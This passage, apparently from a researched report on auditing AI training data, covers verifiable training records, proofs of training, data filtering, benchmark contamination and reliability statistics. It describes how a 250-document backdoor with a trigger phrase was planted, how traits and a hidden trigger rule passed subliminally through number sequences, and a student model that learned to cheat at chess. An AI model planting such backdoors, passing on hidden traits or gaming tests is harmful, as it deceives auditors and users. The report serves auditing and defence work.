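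Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the checking into the training run. Their software writes a signed entry for every update to the weights, with a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each entry links to the previous one, and its "before" fingerprint must match the previous entry's "after" fingerprint, so an undeclared update between the two breaks the chain. The software also replays a random 1% of the updates during training. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests on two chips, it increased training time by at most 19%.

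The software almost always detected undeclared text when the team spread it evenly over a training run in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' test, which uses less compute, did not reliably detect such additions. The software would usually miss an attack confined to a single update, because it has only a 1% chance of replaying that update.

A verifier can use the finished record to check whether a given text was in the data. The check finds only exact matches, so it would miss a lightly edited copy. The developer also runs the software on its own machines. To keep the software fast, Liu and Sharma rely on a component with deliberately scrambled code, and they assume the developer can't forge, extract or alter it. This is a strong assumption because the developer has skilled engineers and full control of the computer.

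### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Choi and colleagues' verifier has to see the data, the weights and the code, and needs hardware that can repeat the training. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so the verifier would need only a description of the training procedure. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for training as a proof that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset.

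To make a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer's software rewrites the training calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers and commits to the values that solve them. The verifier can't check billions of equations individually, so the protocol compresses them. One common technique, sumcheck, tests claims that a list of terms adds up to a given total. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the two sides use it to turn the claim into one about half as many terms. A claim about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A developer whose sum is wrong would have to guess the random numbers in advance to pass. Random masking keeps the messages from revealing the data or the weights.

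If the proof passes, the committed weights came from applying the stated procedure to the committed data, unless the developer has broken the underlying cryptography. The auditor doesn't have to trust an inspector or a chip manufacturer. But the proof usually doesn't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

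The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. These figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The underlying studies used different hardware and settings, so only large differences between the figures are informative.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
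| One step of ordinary training | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| The same | Language model, 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Processing a 2,048-token prompt | Language model, 13 billion | 803 seconds |
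| Writing an answer | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |

Proofs about a model's answers have become fast, at least for Gemma 4, but they don't show what it trained on. The largest language models with proofs of training have 13 billion parameters, and those proofs cover only fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Proving such a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At that rate, a proof of Olmo 3's 47 days of training would take the same machines about 129 years. An earlier estimate, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, put the overhead of proving training at a factor of about 500,000.

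Proofs are slow partly because AI chips have special circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that for one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the software used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fitted on one chip only because it handled the layers one at a time. The proof uses a whole-number version of the calculation that differs slightly from what the training chips did, so it covers a close approximation of the training run, not the exact run.

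Liang and colleagues avoid much of the computation by having the developer prove only how a finished model scores on a text. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The times in the table are sums of separately measured operations, and the computation required doesn't depend on how long the model trained. An auditor could ask for the prediction penalty on a disputed book and use it to run a membership inference test on a closed model, without relying on the developer to report the number honestly. But all the usual weaknesses of those tests would remain, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

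Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think an auditor could verify a full pretraining run if the proof covers only a sample of it. In their design, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's structure, then publishes hashes of intermediate results throughout training. Devices that the auditor trusts record the traffic between the machines. The auditor picks steps at random, the developer repeats them, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the sampled calculations match the hashes and the traffic. The design would also keep the model's structure secret.

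They estimate that it would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away. They also list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token and include several of the largest open-weight models. Like any method based on sampling, it also has difficulty detecting very rare violations.

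### Checks inside secure hardware

Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter through software. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it loaded. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this protection can now extend to AI chips and the connections between them. If the sealed program hashes the training data, trains the model and hashes the result, the attestation links the data to the model without revealing either.

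Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system, PAL\*M, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. A large training set doesn't fit in the sealed memory, so the program has to fetch documents from an ordinary disk, where the developer could tamper with them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each document, together with its position in the dataset, as the program reads it. It multiplies the hashes to produce a fingerprint of the dataset, which changes if a document is replaced. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the documents in random order and still produce a predictable fingerprint.

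The team trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuned larger models with up to 8 billion. Hashing and attestation added up to 5.6% to training time and at most 2.3% to fine-tuning time. These figures exclude the overhead of secure mode itself. For models answering questions, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this overhead is under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

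This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor must trust that Intel and NVIDIA designed the chips properly and kept the signing keys safe. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the wires between components, which matters when the company under audit houses the machines. They leave training across many machines to future work, although every leading model needs it. FAR.AI's summary of a research meeting in May, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes that current secure hardware is generally unsuitable for large-scale training.

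Another approach keeps only the checking inside the secure area. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary fast chip does the heavy calculations, and a small trusted program repeats a random selection of them. This makes older equipment usable, but the auditor again relies on a sample.

### Asking questions about data nobody outside can see

An auditor may be able to learn something useful about training data without verifying the whole training run. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined, which makes privacy software, showed how an outside evaluator could search a dataset without seeing any of the real documents. EleutherAI held the data. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure but invented contents, and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI then inspected the program, ran it on the real data, and reviewed the results before releasing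 a summary.

The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, plus a collection from the UK's AI Safety Institute with many mentions of three biological agents. The agents were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The evaluator searched by keyword, and the program flagged about 60 documents:

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
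|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

The search for "subtilis" did best, probably because people write that name in fewer ways. For the two viruses, most of the flagged documents were irrelevant, and the search still missed about two in five of the relevant ones. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* explains that the project was a demonstration of the procedure, and that a better search method could have replaced this one. The team could calculate these percentages because it knew which documents were relevant. An auditor searching a real developer's corpus wouldn't know that and couldn't read the missed documents to find out what went wrong, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy before they submit it.

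This arrangement is less intrusive for the developer than the inspection in the *New York Times* case, where the newspapers' own team searched the data. It also gives the developer more control, including a chance to reject an awkward question. But the evaluator had to trust that EleutherAI had run the program on the promised data, a problem the two organisations left for later. A published root could fix which dataset they had agreed on, and secure hardware could attest that the approved program read all of it. An auditor would still need the training record to know that the model had learned from that dataset and no other.

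### What stays outside the record

All these methods depend on a record that the developer agrees to make, and the developer can train outside that record. After a run with a complete transcript, a company could train the model a little longer on undeclared text and release that version. If the weights are public, an auditor can detect this by comparing their hash with the last one in the record. If users reach the model only through a website, the auditor also needs proof of which weights are producing the answers. Anthropic has said it will develop a prototype that signs a model's outputs for this purpose, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Chips could also log the weights they hold, so that auditors could catch whole training runs that a company never declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that this kind of logging was one to five years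 away.

A record can also list the right text but the wrong source. A pirated e-book and a purchased copy of the same file have the same hash, so a proof of the training calculations could not have settled the authors' case against Anthropic. To check how a developer got its copy, an auditor needs receipts, licences and download logs.

Text written by other models raises a similar difficulty. A flawless proof for GPT-6 Astra could show which synthetic documents it trained on, but not which books and websites had shaped the three older models that wrote those documents. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest linking attestations into a chain, where one could show which model wrote a document and another could show what that model had trained on.

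Such a chain would soon reach a model that has no record. Choi and colleagues could run their memory test on the Pythia models because the developer, EleutherAI, had published the exact order of the training data. Few developers have done that. A developer that didn't plan for an audit may not have kept the order, the checkpoints or the settings. It could still build a hash tree over its old files, but publishing the root would prove only what was on its disks at that time.

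## If auditors could read all the data, could they predict the model's behaviour?

If a developer handed over its whole training corpus, with proof that the model had learned from nothing else, an auditor could make some good predictions before testing the model. Most would be about what the model knows. For example, it can't recite a private phone number that appears nowhere in the corpus, except by luck, and it will probably know little about a village that appears on only three pages.

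Memorised text is partly predictable too, because models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in the training data. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* were both in Books3, yet Cooper and colleagues could recover almost all of the first from Llama 3.1 70B and almost none of the second, most likely because the web holds far more copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*. An auditor with only a list of books would expect the model to memorise both novels about equally, but counting the copies in the full corpus would give the auditor a better chance of predicting the difference.

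### Taking knowledge out

The best evidence that data controls what a model knows comes from experiments that remove some of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used an ordinary corpus for one model and removed text related to biological weapons from the data for the others. They then tested the models with harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous knowledge, such as virology.

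To build the filter, the team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8.4% of the main corpus. The strictest filter deleted everything flagged. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which let about half of them through. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

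The usual test for this knowledge, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge appeared unharmed.

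The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

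In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

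Models can learn from fragments of documents, which is one reason to look below the document level. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could manage some basic French although it was trained on English documents, some of which quoted a French phrase or two. An auditor who had sorted the corpus by each document's main language would have reported no French and predicted that the model couldn't use it.

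All these models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but that trend may not hold for models trained with thousands of times more compute.

Predictions from the data can fail even when they are only about what a model knows. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, and a product with web search could retrieve such a passage. The team also added deliberately false biology documents to the training data. They expected the models to do worse on the test, and an auditor who had read the documents would probably have predicted the same, but the models often did better. The team suspects that the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

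Predicting dispositions is harder still. Teams led by Maini and Li filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data, and some of their models were easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge and can be learned from many kinds of text. A precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees them can't state it. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

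### Two hundred and fifty documents

The proportions of a corpus can also mislead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) showed that nonsense can matter even when it makes up only 0.0002% of the training text, a share that a reader would reasonably ignore.

The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the input. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models of four sizes. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained versions with half and double the amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, making 72 models in all.

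Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up a shrinking share of it:

| Model size (parameters) | Standard training data | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The backdoor was about equally strong in all the models, though it should have been much weaker in the largest if the poisoned documents' share of the training data mattered. The team measured its strength by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next one. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.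 The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

The team also planted a trigger that switched the output of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from English to German, and success again depended on the number of planted examples the model had seen. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, about the same number of planted examples worked whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

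Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study also tested only simple behaviours, and an attacker might need many more documents to teach a software agent to sabotage one particular kind of task. Apertus's corpus is about 58 times the size of the largest one they tested, so applying the figure of 250 to it assumes that the pattern continues.

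Anyone who opened one of the planted documents would notice something wrong with it, but it is hard to find 250 of them among billions and then predict what they will do. An auditor could not have learned from the text that 100 such documents were harmless and 250 were not, and it took 72 training runs to find that out.

The share of bad data does affect a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger fractions of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The loss grew approximately as a power of the corrupted fraction, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. They did not measure backdoors, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about 250 documents.

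### Traits that no reader can see

A planted document at least contains the trigger and the gibberish, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from text that shows no sign of it. They called this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a number or a separator, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences. The student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

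*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This makes sense because the same weights affect many of a model's outputs, so changing them to favour owls also slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers the model writes. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights can match those probabilities by changing its own weights in a similar direction, which also gives it the preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that, for a student with the same starting weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher.

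A liking for owls is harmless, so Dubiński and colleagues tried traits that might matter more:

| The teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Result in the student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before this training |
| Replying in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with men's names |
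| Cheating at computer chess | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before this training |

The French rule is a backdoor, and the student learned it from data with no names or French. But for the French and chess results in the table, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. When the team used only the numbers, it needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. The students were always weaker than their teachers. The team describes the work as proof that such transfer can happen, but did not establish how much it matters in commercial training.

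Later experiments by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that the teacher and student models don't strictly need a shared starting point, though having one made a very large difference in these tests. They worked mostly with Pythia models of 160 million parameters. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models trained on each other's numbers.

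Tang and colleagues also tested a method that is becoming common in post-training, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token as a guide. Preferences again passed between different models, this time with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. An auditor who read all the text from such a run would see only the student's writing, because a text archive would not include the teacher's probabilities.

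OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training text with three older models. To judge whether traits could have passed to Astra through that text, an auditor would need to know how the four models' weights are related and exactly what Astra learned from the older models' output.

The hidden signal is still in the data, and a model can sometimes help find it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction the teacher had probably been following. They kept the student's original weights fixed and put a block of numbers where its standing instructions would normally go, adjusting the numbers until the model predicted the suspicious dataset as well as possible. Then they asked the model to put those numbers into words, and kept the wording that best fitted the data. Of 20 instructions recovered this way, 18 named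 the right animal. When a language model instead proposed instructions after seeing samples of the data and the scores of earlier proposals, it named the right animal in none of 20 attempts.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tuned copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compared the changes in the weights, without examining the text. A skill such as coding should affect some copies more than others, while a trait of the teacher should affect all of them about equally. When the team isolated the most consistent change and exaggerated it, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers on other subjects.

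Both methods have mostly been tried on animal preferences. To use them, an auditor needs the original weights and the ability to run training on them, as well as a copy of the data.

### Working backwards from an answer

When a model has given a troubling answer, an auditor can ask which training documents contributed to it. Retraining the model without each suspected document would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which work from the finished model. These estimate how much more probable the answer would have become if a document had counted a little more in training, which is slightly different from the effect of removing it.

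For a training document z and an answer q, the estimate is

influence of z on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the prediction penalty that training lowers. ∇L(z) lists, for each weight in the model, how the penalty on the document would change if that weight moved slightly. ∇L(q) is the corresponding list for the answer. If the two lists largely agree, a change that helps the model predict the document also makes the answer more probable. H describes how quickly the average penalty on the whole corpus rises as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less importance to changes that would sharply raise that average penalty.

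H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need 49 quintillion entries. No computer can store that many, so researchers use simplified versions that ignore most of the interactions between weights. They also need a separate ∇L(z) for each document. Computing these for an entire corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once, so an auditor would normally narrow the search first, for instance to documents that share words with the answer.

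The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible penalty, though developers usually stop training large models before that point. It further assumes that the effects of documents add up in proportion to their number, so 250 similar documents would have two and a half times the influence of 100. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents failed to create the backdoor and 250 created it reliably. Influence scores could therefore understate the danger of a group of documents that are harmless in smaller numbers.

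The method can still be more informative than a search for matching words, because a document can influence an answer without sharing its wording. It can also point to particular passages. Grosse and colleagues, whose work Rathi and Radford describe, computed influence token by token and found that it varied a great deal within a single document. An auditor should treat the results as candidates and, where possible, confirm their influence by retraining a smaller model without them.

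### Same data, different systems

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue in *Auditing AI* that access to the training data would not let an auditor check whether a system meets a given standard. In their example of hiring software, a developer can use the same dataset to build a system that discriminates by race or gender or one that doesn't. At best, they write, the data narrows down the set of likely models.

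One developer might train a system on a company's records to predict which applicants past managers hired, and so reproduce any prejudice those managers had. Another could use the same records to predict which employees did well in the job, then check the results for each group and correct them. An auditor who had only the records couldn't tell the two systems apart.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured an example in language models while studying a different question in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves, training only a small set of added weights. They generated the teacher's data in the same way each time but varied the size of this set. The student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers about animals with the smallest set in this comparison, 50% with a set sixteen times larger, and 22%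 with the largest.

The standing instructions mattered even more. When the team fine-tuned the student under instructions that called it ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under those instructions and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual ones, with the same data and weights. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile, and in their tests it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later found it in a Pythia model after retraining all the weights, so whether it survives such retraining may also depend on the model and the settings.

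Cen and colleagues prefer access to the finished model, which they think would let an auditor determine "unambiguously" how it behaves under different conditions. That is too optimistic for a language model. An auditor who tested the wolf-loving student only under Qwen's usual instructions would have found nothing unusual. Their argument about the data is stronger, but it doesn't show that auditors can learn nothing about behaviour from the data. The filtering experiments show that an auditor can sometimes conclude from the data, with fair confidence, that a model lacks a certain kind of knowledge.

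### Using the data in an audit

An auditor can use the training data to decide what to test. A strange phrase that appears in 250 otherwise unrelated documents is worth trying in a prompt. If the developer screened for dangerous chemistry only in English, the auditor should ask the model about it in other languages too. For a medical chatbot, the auditor could look for conditions on which the corpus contains almost only outdated advice, and test those first.

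Access to the data also helps with known faults. If the model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the auditor can search for that dose, rank the documents by their estimated influence on the answer, and ask the developer to correct them and repeat the last stage of training. If the error remains, the cause may be elsewhere, perhaps in the rules used to grade the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

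An auditor may need only the data to check claims about the data itself. Cen and colleagues mention the balance of a dataset between demographic groups, how carefully the company cleaned it, and where each item came from. They add that such records can also help someone contest a decision made with an AI system.

Access to all the data would help auditors check developers' claims about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, how they had removed it, or how they had checked the result. With the corpus and the rejected documents, an auditor could rerun the filter and estimate how much it had missed. That would show whether the developer had removed most of the text on biological weapons. If the developer also claimed that its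 chatbot could not help anyone build such a weapon, the auditor would have to test the chatbot with web search switched on.

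## How much does a clean test record show about future reliability?

Suppose an auditor tests a finished chatbot, with web search switched on, in 10,000 conversations of the kind its users have, and finds no dangerous answer. If the chatbot has a fixed probability p of failing in any one conversation, and the conversations are independent, the probability of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor can't work out p from a clean record but can rule out high values. A chatbot that failed once in a hundred conversations would almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000. By convention, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

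(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that companies' models answer billions of queries a day. The last column below is based on one billion queries a day.

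| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still compatible with them | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need as many clean tests as users have conversations in three days.

### An argument from aircraft software

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To expect to see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies at once for 114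 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no other information should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions,

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t is as long as the clean test period t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a thousand clean hours give only even odds of another thousand. Likewise, 10,000 clean test conversations give even odds that the next 10,000 will all be clean, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the next billion will be.

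A developer could also cite the success of its earlier models as evidence that a new one will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of argument. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models, the next one still has a one in seven chance of being bad. This calculation also assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a good measure of similarity for software.

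Engineers outside software can often assume that similar conditions will produce similar results. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will normally hold 40, so a test with a heavy load covers all the lighter ones. But software failures tend to come from particular combinations of inputs, so a program that handles two similar inputs correctly can still fail on a third.

Fixing the faults that testers find helps less and less as testing goes on, because common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rarely triggered. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military-style command and control system in which testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running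 time.

Computers have since become much faster, and developers can now run millions of tests on a chatbot. Looking back on their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought that its basic message still held. They added that when mass testing becomes cheap, people have more reason to doubt whether the testing equipment and the marking are trustworthy. This is a serious problem for chatbots, since other language models often do the marking. If the marker recognises only a share d of the failures, the limit rises to

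p ≈ 3/(n × d)

A marker that misses half of the wrong answers doubles the limit from 300,000 failures a day to 600,000. If the marker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, such as a plausible but excessive drug dose, no number of tests will reveal it.

### Where the test questions come from

All these calculations assume that the test cases are statistically representative of what the software will meet in operation, a requirement Littlewood and Strigini stated explicitly. They also knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. Engineers testing a flight control system can at least list the sensors and describe the conditions in which aircraft fly.

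Nobody can make such a list for a general chatbot. People can type anything in any language, attach any file, and base their next question on the last answer. They can also leave out important symptoms, as some of Bean and colleagues' volunteers did.

A small difference between testing and use can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a share w of real conversations is of a kind that the tests never covered. In the worst case, the model fails in all of them, so the most the auditor can conclude is

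failure rate ≤ (1 − w) × 3/n + w

If w is 1% and n is 10,000, the limit is about 1.03%, or 10.3 million failures a day. Running a million tests of the same kind would lower the limit only to about 1%. The model is unlikely to fail in every unfamiliar conversation, but an auditor can't rule that out from the test record alone.

Users also change what they do. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model, and that people start using models in new settings as the models become more capable. Someone who gets good answers to simple tax questions may soon ask about a complicated inheritance. Drawing test questions at random from the developer's usage logs is probably the best method available to an auditor, but the logs only cover past use, which may differ from future use.

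The auditor of a closed model also does not know which test questions resemble the training corpus. A model may answer a familiar question from memory and fail on a new one of the same difficulty, so the calculation can overestimate reliability if familiar questions are more common in testing than in use. They probably are, because researchers publish popular tests on the web, where crawlers collect them along with discussions of the answers.

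### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Closed data undermines testing most directly here. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, asked it whether tweets were for or against a target such as Hillary Clinton. They used a public set of labelled tweets that another team had already tried on an earlier version. One measure of accuracy was about 12 points higher in the version of 30 January 2023. Aiyappa and colleagues could not tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had trained it on the other team's queries, and concluded that outsiders could not rule out contamination.

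*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes test questions that reach a closed model through its training data from those that reach it through users, whose prompts a company may collect and train on. An auditor who sends a secret test to a company's server may therefore be giving the company the questions.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects, shows how far contamination can spread before anyone acts on it. For each problem, a model is given a description of a bug and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection, and it became a standard measure of progress.

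In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details of each problem. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem after receiving little more than its identification number.

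OpenAI also asked engineers to examine 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that the description did not mention. One problem required a setting called "edit_only", and while working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's developers had introduced such a setting at around that version. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so a very high score on this test could be a sign of contamination.

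The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the problems during training, and OpenAI reports signs that this helped, but it doesn't show how many points this added. It therefore doesn't fully support OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of that rise may have been real progress. With access to the training corpora, an auditor could search for all 500 problems, as Elazar and colleagues did for other tests, and compare scores on those that were present with scores on those that were absent.

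OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the public problems. If only 70% of the problems were sound, a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of the broken problems had hidden tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For an auditor who wants to know whether software will work, tests that are too lax are worse than tests that are too strict.

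A developer can also raise a score without having a copy of the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to behave better and measured the effect with a set of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the same test to about zero, and the paper found that some training of this broader kind carried over to very different situations.

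A search for copied test questions might find nothing in either training set. The auditor would need to look for training examples of the same kind as the test questions, or use a second test that the developer had not prepared for.

### Right once and right every time

An auditor who asks a question only once can misjudge a model's reliability, even if the question is uncontaminated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, with small changes to the wording or the picture within each group. Each model answered every question six times, and the team used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each.

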